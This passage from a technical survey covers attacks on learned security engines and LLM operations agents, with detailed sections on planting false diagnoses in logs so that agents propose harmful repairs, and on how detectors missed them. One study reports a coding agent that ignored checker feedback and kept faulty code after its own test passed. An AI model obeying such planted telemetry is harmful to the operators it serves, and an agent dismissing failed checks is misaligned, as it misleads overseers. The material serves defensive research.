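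The remedy is often a configuration change, such as editing a firewall rule, installing a different software version, or turning encryption on or off for an internal connection.

Outsiders write some of the text that the agent receives. When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the server may log the requested address, the browser's name and the page the visitor came from, all of which the visitor's own software supplies. Tickets contain customers' words, and an agent that reads security advisories takes in text from anyone who can publish one.

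A language model receives logs and other outside text in the same stream as its operator's instructions, and nothing in the stream forces it to treat one part as orders and another as data. Outside text can therefore act as an instruction or as evidence. In an ordinary prompt injection, the text contains a command to drop the current task for another. Text that acts as evidence instead gives a false cause for the problem, so the agent chooses a harmful repair as part of its normal work. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a log, but they can't train it to ignore the events the log records, because an operations agent has no other information to work from.

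### Telemetry that suggests the wrong repair

Pasquini and colleagues automated the second kind of attack. Their program explores a target's public website, finds inputs that produce errors, and sends requests that write a false diagnosis into the logs. The errors also set off the alert that activates the agent. In most tests, the alert went off after more than 100 failed web requests in a minute. The attacker needed no account on the target's servers and no knowledge of the agent. Han and colleagues, by contrast, had assumed their attacker could falsify the reported status of particular machines.

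Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, in AIOpsLab, a benchmark environment with three demonstration applications. Flash adds supervision of the workflow and takes past failures into account. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to propose one of three remedies: installing software from a source the attacker controls, going back to a version with known vulnerabilities, or weakening the configuration. The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of 180 trials, which covered 36 combinations with five runs each.

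| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | vulnerable version 93%, attacker's software source 88%, weaker configuration 88% |

(A separate count lists 13 failures among the 60 hotel runs, which would make that rate 78%.)

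The weaker configuration is the closest match to the engines in earlier sections. For example, switching from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP for the routine requests that check whether a service is running is a decision-level downgrade. The other two remedies are worse because they let an attacker run code on the server. An engine that could only choose among approved ciphers could not carry them out.

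The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders could write only to its records of requested addresses, and the encoding of web addresses garbled the attacker's text. The results for the shop show that an attacker needs little access. Only about 5.5% of the requests left the attacker's text in the shop's telemetry, yet the attack succeeded in 92% of the runs.

Pasquini and colleagues tried ten well-known prompt-injection openings on the easiest combination of application, agent and model to attack, and none succeeded. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the log entries as malicious. Among dedicated detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 flagged none of the false diagnoses, and the research detector DataSentinel flagged 15%. These detectors look for text that tries to take over the model, which a false diagnosis does not do.

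Human review may help less than one would hope, because agents often added true details to the attacker's story. In one case, an agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not known, and added it to the explanation. An operator who checks that detail will find it correct, which makes the rest of the explanation more believable.

The 90% success rate may not predict results on a live system. The applications had no real fault during the attacks, so there was no true explanation to compete with the attacker's. A trial counted as a success when the agent proposed the attacker's remedy, whether or not a person would have approved it. Another language model judged whether the proposal matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% (an illustrative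 95% bound). The models are also old. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, resisted the attacks better than GPT-4o, so the newest models may resist better still, but the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 still proposed the harmful remedy in 82% of its runs.

Removing the alert made a modest difference. When the agent instead inspected the system on a schedule, the attack on the same combination of Flash and GPT-4.1 succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

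### Removing the outsiders' text

The defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, AIOpsShield, doesn't try to recognise malicious text. It removes everything that an outsider could have written.

Before the agent is deployed, the defender sends the application many requests that contain a harmless marker. Any log entry, measurement or trace in which the marker appears has a field that outsiders can fill. For each such entry, a language model then writes a template that separates trusted fields, such as the time and the error code, from untrusted ones, such as a user name. After deployment, the shield replaces every untrusted value with a label like "User 12" before the text reaches the agent. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused forty errors. The raw logs stay intact for human investigators.

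The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. No attack succeeded with the shield in place. Pasquini and colleagues also ran the agent without an attacker on 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. The agent failed every run of five tasks in both conditions, so those tasks could not have shown a drop in performance.

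The shield's perfect score against the attacks is limited evidence of robustness, because the shield finds untrusted fields with the same crawler and request generator that the attack uses to find places for its text. It was therefore likely to cover every place that the attack could reach. A more demanding test would use an attacker who knows about the shield and searches for an entry point that the crawler missed. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that defenders add such points by hand, since defenders can read the source code and most attackers can't. The researchers acknowledge that the shield may fail on logs without a regular structure, and that it can't stop an attacker who poisons another input, for instance by adding a malicious tool to the agent's toolbox. The shield also leaves counts and averages unchanged, so an attacker can still steer the agent with a flood of errors, as with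 the numerical engines.

This defence has a further problem in security work, because it assumes that text from users helps little in finding the cause of a technical fault. When the fault is an intrusion, that text may be the main evidence, since a requested address can contain the exploit itself. A shield that replaces the address with "URL 16" protects the agent from false explanations but also hides the attack that the agent should detect.

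Pasquini and colleagues expect their method to work on agents in security operations centres, which process similar logs in a similar way, but they leave testing this to future work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to, and cites only the original study for the attack and the defence. It is unclear whether anyone has independently repeated the original experiment. It would be worth repeating on a current model, in a system where a real fault and a false explanation appear together.

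### An agent that proposes access rules

Microsoft already offers customers the Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which works directly on security settings in Microsoft Entra, the service that manages an organisation's user accounts. The agent is part of Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model assistant for security staff. Conditional Access rules set the conditions for signing in, such as requiring a second proof of identity or a managed device.

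According to a June 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation, the agent runs every 24 hours and by default looks for users and applications that have appeared since the previous day. It can create a new rule without approval, but only in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have done and blocks nobody. Administrators can require approval for creating report-only rules too. AdminDroid, an administration software vendor, gives a matching description in a September 2026 copy, saying that the agent doesn't turn on new rules or add users to existing ones without approval.

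Once administrators accept a rule, they can introduce it in stages. Microsoft describes a five-phase plan that starts with small, low-risk groups. The agent bases the plan on sign-in data and existing rules, but administrators control the choice of groups, the pace and the deployment, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*. In the walkthrough *Optimize Conditional Access Agent in Entra to Fix Security Blind Spots*, the agent creates the rule for a phased rollout already enabled, so the decisive approval is the decision to start the rollout.

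The agent's own permissions are less certain. Microsoft said at the time of the June 2025 preview that the agent ran as the user who had enabled it, and that starting it required at least the Security Administrator role. An agent with a person's identity generally has that person's rights, so its software rather than its account limited what it did. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), which tracks edits to the manuals, lists permissions among the agent's advanced settings in January 2026, so Microsoft may have changed the arrangement since.

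These steps leave an attacker much less opportunity than the fully automatic agents in AIOpsLab do. A false input would have to get through a trial in report-only mode, an administrator's review and a gradual rollout. But the trial is better at catching rules that are too strict than rules that are too lax. The report lists the sign-ins a rule would block, such as those from the finance department, while a sign-in that a rule wrongly allows looks like any other. A sign-in has to satisfy every rule that applies to it, so a new rule normally adds protection. Proposals to merge existing rules, which the preview version also produced, are riskier because a merger can drop a condition.

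The tracker's January 2026 entry also lists custom instructions and a connection, still in preview, to the ticketing system ServiceNow. A tester would want to know whether text from outside the organisation, such as the name of a newly added application or a sentence in a ticket, can reach the model and change what it recommends.

### False and true reports of broken algorithms

An engine that chooses encryption algorithms should respond when someone breaks one of them. News of a break arrives as papers, mailing-list posts and headlines, so the engine has to act on text. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a false report, without ever contacting the target, and a single report could reach every engine that reads the same sources. False reports can also be honest mistakes by qualified people, which are even harder to filter out.

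On April 10, 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper on lattice problems, the family of mathematical problems on which Kyber and Dilithium rely. One of them is learning with errors, in which an attacker tries to recover a secret list of numbers $s$ from many equations of the form

$$b_i = \langle a_i, s \rangle + e_i \pmod q.$$

The attacker knows every $a_i$ and $b_i$, but the small random errors $e_i$ hide the secret. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed that if $q is large enough compared with the errors, a quantum computer could solve this problem in polynomial time, so the work would grow only moderately with the size of the problem.

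Chen wrote in the paper that the result did not break the algorithms NIST was standardising. With errors of constant size, the method needed a $q$ of at least roughly $n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the secret. Kyber uses an $n$ between 512 and 1,024, so $n^2$ is at least 262,144, far above its $q$ of 3,329.

Dilithium appeared to be in more danger because its $q$ of 8,380,417 is larger than $n^2$. Danilo Gligoroski pointed this out in a thread that D P (2024) opened on NIST's public mailing list, and asked whether it was a serious threat. About three hours later, Yunlei Zhao replied that the theorem compares $q$ with $m^2$, where $m$ is the number of equations and must be at least about $n \log q$. For example, if $n = 1{,}024$, then $m$ is about 23,600 and $m^2$ is about 66 times Dilithium's $q$, before counting further factors that the theorem leaves unspecified. An engine that compared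 $q$ with $n^2$ would have dropped Dilithium by mistake even if the paper had been right. Another participant, Divesh Aggarwal, thought the discussion was premature and urged people to check the proof first.

For several days the public record got more confusing. On April 16, *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Shmueli, 2024) reported an error in Chen's paper. On April 17, the news site The Quantum Insider ran the headline *Scientist Says New Quantum Algorithm Can Crack Key PQC Method* (2024). On April 18, Chen added a notice that step 9 of the algorithm contained a bug he didn't know how to fix. An update to *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (Schneier, 2024) records the notice and quotes Chen's thanks to Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, who had found the bug independently that day. On April 19, Shmueli withdrew the note. An engine that searched for news on April 17 would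 have found a serious paper, a rebuttal that its author would withdraw two days later, and a headline that overstated the paper's claims.

The second case began similarly, but the claim turned out to be true. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST competition for additional signature algorithms. In 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in HAWK. After about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already worked out how to recover the secret key from such a symmetry, and van Gent told Leiden University (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove that an attacker now needs to solve lattice problems of only about half the previous dimension.

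For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. Anthropic released code for this version, with an expected running time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, and larger keys remain impractical to attack. Anthropic reports that the method doesn't affect other lattice schemes.

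Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, so they had weeks to examine it before it was published on July 28. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, the first independent confirmation appeared on the mailing list about five hours after publication, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page on the competition now records the withdrawal. The Hacker News article still described HAWK as a candidate, so an engine that relied on the article would soon have been out of date.

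### Before anyone has checked the claim

Checking the researchers' reputations or verifying a signature on the document would not have distinguished these cases, because both claims came from real experts who believed them. But the HAWK attack can be tested by running it. A sceptic can generate a new HAWK-256 key pair, give the code only the public key and see whether it recovers the private key, which takes about 355 core-hours. (The code should run on an isolated machine, because malicious "proof" code would be another way to attack the engine.) Chen's algorithm could not be tested this way because it needs a large quantum computer. Many other results can't be tested by running them either. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic announced an attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher that would take far too much computation to run. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed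 nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

An engine will therefore face claims that it has no quick way of checking. What it should do in the meantime depends on the alternatives available. Take an unconfirmed claim that a quantum algorithm breaks Kyber, read by an engine that protects long-lived secrets:

| Response | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Kyber alone | Nothing changes | A future quantum computer can decrypt traffic recorded now |
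| Switch from Kyber to elliptic curves | Traffic loses its protection against quantum computers | A future quantum computer can decrypt it anyway |
| Combine Kyber with Classic McEliece | Connections become slower | Traffic stays protected if McEliece holds |

(This comparison is an illustration and doesn't come from the sources.) Switching to elliptic curves is never better than keeping Kyber, because a quantum computer breaks elliptic curves too. Yet an engine might well switch after a false report that Kyber is broken, since "stop using the broken algorithm" sounds like sensible advice. An attacker who records traffic would want the engine to do this. Combining two algorithms that rest on different mathematics is much safer. A false report then wastes time and bandwidth but doesn't weaken secrecy. A reasonable rule is that an engine may add protection in response to an unchecked claim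 but never remove any.

Some devices can't follow this rule, because even the smallest McEliece public key would take up about half the working memory of the smallest device that Noetzold and colleagues tested. An attacker could also use the rule to slow a network down by publishing one alarming claim after another. Where adding protection isn't possible, the engine should keep its current setting and notify a person. Any extra protection should expire unless someone confirms the claim that prompted it.

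Signatures are less urgent than encryption, because forging a login signature is useless once the session ends. Signed firmware is an exception, because devices may keep accepting it for years.

Claims that an algorithm is broken can also be true and urgent. Anthropic recalls that an attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition. An engine that waited for a formal announcement would have kept using SIKE after the attack. The engine also needs to know exactly what an attack breaks. The HAWK attack is a reason to take HAWK off the list but not to drop Dilithium, although headlines could describe both as lattice signatures.

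Unchecked claims will probably become more common. Anthropic expects models to produce cryptographic results faster than researchers can validate them, which would lengthen the period in which an engine must act without knowing whether a result is correct.

### Replacing an algorithm with no attacker present

After a true report that an algorithm is broken, someone has to replace it in working software, possibly a language-model agent. Agents can make mistakes in this work even without an attacker. *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (Alquwayfili, 2025; current version includes tests from September 2026) asked coding agents to convert a small file-signing program from RSA to ML-DSA-44, the lightest version of Dilithium. A written specification fixed the key format and a context value that every signature must include.

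Each finished program had to pass 40 checks. Some tested whether it could verify its own signatures, and others tested whether it could exchange keys and signatures with OpenSSL, an independent implementation. Three open models in four configurations made 160 attempts.

| Model | Text the model could hold at once | Verified its own signatures | Passed all 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 32,000 tokens | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
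| Qwen3.8 | 128,000 tokens | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8 | 32,000 tokens | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 128,000 tokens | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Of the 52 programs that passed their own sign-and-verify test, 12 failed the external requirements. In two examples, the program stored its keys in the wrong format and read them back with a matching error, so signing and verifying worked but OpenSSL rejected the key files. An agent that writes both the program and its tests can easily repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

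In half the attempts, the agent could also ask a checker for a list of failed requirements. Access to the checker did not raise the success rate in any configuration. One agent learned from the checker that OpenSSL could not load its keys, ran its own local test again, saw it pass and left the code unchanged.

Two current commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, did far better, and each passed every check on both of its attempts. Four successes on one small program are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they suggest that the failures reflect the weaker models and their settings more than the task. Alquwayfili measured only whether the programs met the specification, not whether anyone could exploit the errors.

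These ordinary failures complicate tests of an engine against attackers. When an agent replaces an algorithm, a badly formatted key may cause connections to other machines to fail. If the system responds to failure by reverting to an older algorithm, that mistake could produce the same downgrade as an attack. A tester who counts downgrades under attack therefore also needs to count them in runs without an attacker, using signatures that a separate implementation has verified.

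## Training, certifying and testing a robust policy

An engine that trained only under ordinary conditions has never had to cope with a deliberately false reading. Adversarial training supplies such readings in advance. It sets the policy, which tries to earn a high reward, against an attacker who tries to lower that reward. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, and let $\nu$ be the attacker's rule for replacing the true state $s$ with an altered one from the allowed set $B(s)$. The objective is then

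$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t).$$

The inner minimisation finds the attacker who does the most damage to the current policy. The outer maximisation adjusts the policy to perform as well as possible against that attacker. Finding the worst attacker exactly is usually infeasible, so practical methods approximate it, and a policy that withstands the approximation may still fail against a stronger attacker.

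### Smoother policies and learned opponents

Zhang and colleagues, who formulated the observation-attack model, found a way to avoid running a full attack at every training step. They proved a limit on how much reward an attacker can take away. The limit depends on how far the policy's action probabilities can move when an allowed alteration replaces the true state. Their method penalises that movement:

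$$\max_\theta\; J(\pi_\theta)-\kappa\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

$J$ is the ordinary expected reward, and $\kappa$ weights the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Suppose an engine picks a strong cipher with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. If the worst false reading changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty for that state is 0.23. If it changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, the penalty is 0.002.

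In a follow-up a year later, most of the same researchers trained a policy against an attacker that also learned. They froze the policy while the attacker learned to defeat it, then froze the attacker while the policy improved, and repeated the cycle. Both studies used simulated robots, and the first also used Atari games. In both, the trained policies kept more of their reward under attack, but the attacker could make only small changes to pixels or to readings such as joint angles.

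An attacker can change some of a security engine's inputs a great deal. If $B(s)$ includes every packet-loss rate from 0 to 100%, the penalty pushes the policy to react the same way to all of them, which amounts to ignoring packet loss. No training method can make an engine adapt its setting to a reading and also be immune to someone who sets that reading at will. Adversarial training can help with inputs that an attacker can change only slightly, and with combinations of inputs where the attacker controls only a few.

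A designer who worries about downgrades should reward the opponent for each session that falls below the required strength, because a downgrade does not necessarily lower the engine's reward.

Newer work suggests that policies learn to beat the opponents they trained against more than opponents in general. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on game-playing agents, including agents for the strategy game StarCraft II. One existing defence retrains the victim against the attack. It works in a zero-sum game between one victim and one attacker, but the paper reports that this robustness collapses when the attackers retrain and their number changes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that attacks designed for one learning algorithm carry over to others,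 so keeping the algorithm secret is weak protection.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) provides a more direct test for network defence, modelling intrusions as paths through a graph of possible attack steps. All of its defenders scored much worse against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The best average score came from a version of Vejde, a learned defender, that had apparently trained with false and missing alerts. Among the defenders that did anything useful, the ordinary version of Vejde had the largest fall in score. Training with noise helped, but it didn't make up for the change to a new attacker, which tended to take a route with fewer observable steps.

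### A certificate for one decision

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing guarantees robustness, though only to a limited kind of input change. It suits an engine like that of Pokharel and colleagues, in which a classifier turns traffic features into a threat level. The smoothing procedure has four steps.

1. Scale every feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation in the training data.
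2. Make many copies of the current reading and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Classify every copy and choose the threat level that comes up most often.
4. Estimate the probability $p_A$ of that level and the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up.

The chosen level then can't change as long as the total alteration of the reading is smaller than the certified radius

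$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the radius is about 0.32. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all features. An attacker who changes only one feature can therefore shift it by up to 0.32 standard deviations and stay inside the radius. If the attacker changes all 32 features used by Pokharel and colleagues equally, the limit for each is 0.057 standard deviations.

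A jammer can easily exceed the certified radius. Suppose, for illustration, that the packet-loss rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in the training data, and jamming raises it from 2% to 30%. That change is 5.6 units, more than 17 times the certified radius. To certify a radius that large with the same probabilities, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4, which would drown out most of the useful information in the feature. The classifier must also remain fairly confident in its answer under the noise, so a defender can't enlarge the radius just by adding more.

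Certifying the setting instead of the attack type can give a larger certified radius. Pokharel and colleagues map both "Exploit" and "Generic" traffic to the highest threat level. If the classifier labels 50% of the noisy copies "Exploit" and 40% "Generic", the radius for the attack type is only 0.03. The highest threat level has a probability of 0.9, the sum of the two, so its radius is at least 0.32.

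*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes how to train policies for larger certificates. The agent trains on noisy observations with a method that widens its decision margin, while a second network learns the values in the usual way and serves as a reference. A wide margin makes a decision stable but not necessarily correct. If the classifier has mistaken an intrusion for normal traffic, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake when the input changes slightly.

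### A certificate for a whole run

An engine makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects the readings it receives next. If a false reading changes one decision, the system moves to a different state, and certificates for the states on the original path no longer apply. An attacker can also watch the engine's responses and save larger alterations to the readings for the decisions that matter most.

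Two methods extend smoothing to sequences. CROP certifies the action in each state and also computes a lower bound on the total reward of a run. One version follows the branches that open up wherever an attacker might flip a decision. Policy smoothing adds noise to every observation and gives a guarantee for the run as a whole, even against an attacker who adapts along the way. The attacker has a total budget $B$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations over all steps. If a run without an attack meets some target with probability $p$, then a run under attack meets it with probability at least

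$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

For a security engine, the target could be that no session uses less than its required strength. With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.25$, for example, a total budget of 0.32 lowers the guarantee from 99% to 85%, and a budget of 1 lowers it to 5%. One false reading that moves one feature by one of its standard deviations uses up the larger budget. A budget of 0.32 spread evenly over 100 decisions allows an alteration of only 0.032 in each.

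The published tests of both methods used Atari games and small control problems such as balancing a pole. Both guarantees cover false observations but not real disturbances such as jamming.

### Combining updates from several sites

Smoothing protects a finished model against false readings, but a model that several sites train together also needs protection from a site that sends a malicious update. Robust aggregation methods, such as the median and the trimmed mean, limit each site's influence on the shared model, however extreme its update. For example, if five sites propose values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20 for one parameter, the last site's proposal pulls the mean to 4.8. The median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 1.03.

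The median fails if malicious sites form a majority. For example, if three of five sites send 20, the median is 20. This is a practical danger where joining is easy, because one attacker can enrol several devices that each count as a site. Weighted schemes have a similar limit, since a few sites with more than half the weight control a weighted median.

A minority of malicious sites can still shift the median. If two malicious sites send 20 and the honest sites send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 1.1, the top of the honest range. A shift like this does little in one round, but training runs for many rounds, and small shifts in the same direction can add up. The shift is larger when honest sites disagree, because their values cover a wider range.

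Sites can also disagree for good reasons. The site that sent 20 might be honest and have old devices that need different treatment. Taking the median would discard what that site learned. Like the mean, the median offers little protection when an attacker disrupts a gateway that most sites share.

### When the network or the attacker changes

Most evidence on whether learned defenders still work outside their training conditions comes from the CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests that use the CybORG simulator. Scores are negative or 0, and 0 means a perfect defence. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley et al., 2022) describes the winning entry in the first contest. The entry had to protect 13 machines from two scripted attackers. BLine uses prior knowledge of the network's layout to go straight to the critical server, while Meander has to explore.

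| Defender | Score against BLine | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against BLine | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller that picks one of the two at each step | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Random choice between the two | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each specialist did more than five times worse against the attacker it had not been trained against. The controller solved this for the two known attackers by identifying which one it faced. The published evaluation does not test the controller against an attacker that starts out like Meander and continues like BLine, though such a test would be useful.

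Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tried changes of this kind in *Beyond CAGE* on six learned defenders that they had entered in the second contest. The best, which combined the votes of several groups of models, had taken second place. Swapping the names and operating systems of two servers, which left the network's structure the same, lowered the best defender's total score from −57 to −172. A similar swap among four user machines, which also changed the order in which the attacker discovered them, resulted in a score of −166. The defender's input assigns fixed positions to each machine, so it had learned facts about particular machines that no longer held. Adding new attack routes did less harm, lowering the same defender's score by about a quarter.

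They also let the Meander attacker exploit machines that it had already compromised. This wastes the attacker's turns, and simple defenders did 10% to 24% better against it, but five of the six learned defenders did 11% to 65% worse. The worst affected learned defender still scored −38, compared with −175 for a simple rule that restores machines after alerts. The learned policies were better than this rule throughout, but their contest scores did not carry over to the modified attacker.

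### Trained attackers in 2026

Small changes to a scripted attacker had already caused problems for defenders, so an attacker that learns should cause more. Masukawa and colleagues trained a new attacker against each frozen defender. The results below are average scores, and lower scores are worse for the defender. The CyberWheel simulator uses a different scale from CAGE 4.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker | Trained language-model planner |
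|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (graph network, CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, version 3 (hierarchical, CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, version 4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL (independent agents, CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO defender (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

In the middle column, the ordinary learning attacker did only a third as much damage to version 4 of H-MARL as the simulator's own script. A tester who relied on that attacker alone could have wrongly reported that the defender resists adaptive attacks. In CyberWheel, though, the same method did slightly more damage than the language-model planner. No single attack was the strongest everywhere, so a robustness test should include several and report the worst result. It also helps to increase the attacker's powers until the defence breaks. If an attacker who can alter everything still fails,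 the attack is probably faulty.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) got a similar result without training anything. They changed the scripted CAGE 4 attacker's probabilities by hand. On a machine it fully controls, the original attacker may spend half its turns exploring further. The modified attacker, called Wrecker, spends 5% of its turns exploring, sabotages more often, and prefers to return to machines it already holds. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and the score of H-MARL Expert, the released version of the hierarchical defender, fell from −136 to −843.

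The −843 is almost the same as the −850 that the trained planner achieved against version 3, which appears to be the same defender, so it is doubtful that the planner found a blind spot peculiar to learned policies. Wrecker is simply more destructive and was not designed around any weakness of H-MARL, so a hand-written defence might suffer just as much. The main comparison by Masukawa and colleagues includes only learned defenders, so it can't separate the two explanations. It does show that scores against the default attacker greatly understate the possible losses.

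Testing a policy against many attackers shows little about its robustness if they are all mild. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other scripted attackers from the same framework as the trained planner. Seven did less damage than the default attacker, and the eighth did only 10% more.

### Attacks that the network allows

A strong simulated attacker may have powers that no real attacker has. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, built the test environment FARLAND with this problem in mind. They object to experiments in which the attacker edits observations or rewards directly, including those of Han and colleagues. In a real network, the attacker would have to tamper with logs and traffic, which encryption and other ordinary protections can prevent. An intruder able to tamper with them might not need to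 deceive the defender.

FARLAND's deceptive attacker uses actions that compromised machines can really perform. It first calculates which observation would mislead the defender most, then uses a probabilistic program (a simulation that can infer probable causes from a given result) to find the actions most likely to produce that observation. Some of these actions imitate ordinary users, for example by copying files between machines. FARLAND also simulates ordinary users, so a defender can't succeed by treating all activity as hostile.

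In the demonstration, a defender on a network of ten machines could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. With a well-chosen algorithm and learning rate, the defender learned to let an ordinary attacker steal files from the decoy instead of the real network. When the researchers let the attacker add actions that looked like those of normal users, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real files most of the time. The demonstration is one small example with one algorithm, and Molina-Markham and colleagues left a full study of their method for calculating deceptive actions to future work.

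The same approach would suit a cryptographic engine. The tester would drop packets on a test link and let the monitoring software measure the loss, rather than typing a new packet-loss rate into the engine's input. Delay and signal quality would then change with the packet loss, as they would under real jamming. The tester could also record how much disruption the attack required, such as minutes of jamming or the number of disrupted handshakes.

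Emulation is much slower than simulation. Molina-Markham and colleagues needed about ten minutes to run one episode on ten emulated machines with real software, and found that an episode on 100 machines could take more than two hours. A simulated episode could take less than a second. A practical compromise is to search for attacks in the simulator and replay the most damaging ones on real or emulated equipment.

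### Scores that hide the security result

Testing a policy against a realistic attack is of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator subtracts a point every time a defender asks to restore a machine, even when it discards the request because the defending agent is still busy. This penalty made up 41% of KEEP's loss under the default attacker. When the researchers switched off the part of H-MARL Expert that avoids such requests, its score fell from −136 to −282, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes and the network was just as safe.

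Chance also affects the scores. Two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 scenarios can differ by up to 14.9 points, because the policy picks some actions at random. Retraining with a different random seed changes the score more. Rice and colleagues repaired KEEP's training program and ran it with three seeds, and the resulting defenders scored −317, −219 and −190. A 50-point gain from one run of a new training method may therefore be due to chance. To support a claim of improved robustness, researchers need several training runs of both the old and the new method.

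Such problems are common. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and checked them for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Only 27 papers fully specified the states, actions, transitions and rewards of their learning problem. As an example of a badly chosen reward, McFadden and colleagues describe one that can give a network defender a high score for locking every account, which makes the network useless.

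Counts of harmful events are easier to interpret than reward scores because a manager can understand them without knowing how the reward was designed. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) reports that an attacker disrupted the network an average of 2, 29 and 99 times against three learned defenders, and 837 and 964 times against two simple rules.

For an engine that chooses encryption, the closest equivalent is the share of sessions that fall below the required strength:

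$$W=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[S(a_t)<q_t\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of sessions, $a_t$ is the setting chosen for session $t$, $S(a_t)$ is its strength, and $q_t$ is the strength that the session's data require. The bracket counts as 1 if the setting is too weak and 0 otherwise. Average strength would be a poor substitute. Imagine 10,000 sessions that all need level 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. One engine uses level 2 for 9,900 of them and level 0 for the other 100, so its average is 1.98. Another always uses level 1. The first engine looks almost twice as strong, but it exposes 100 sessions and the second exposes none. (The example is invented.)

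People should set $q_t$ according to how sensitive the data are and how long they must stay secret. If the engine sets $q_t$ from its own threat estimate, an attacker who makes the network look quiet lowers both the requirement and the setting, so $W$ stays at zero throughout the attack.

The tester should measure $W$ with and without the attacker. An engine could reach $W=0$ by refusing every connection, so the tester should also report the share of failed or refused sessions, the number of switches and the time spent on the fallback. If the engine keeps learning, the tester has to continue measuring after the attack ends, until the engine's choices return to what they were before the attack.

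## Limits enforced outside the learned engine

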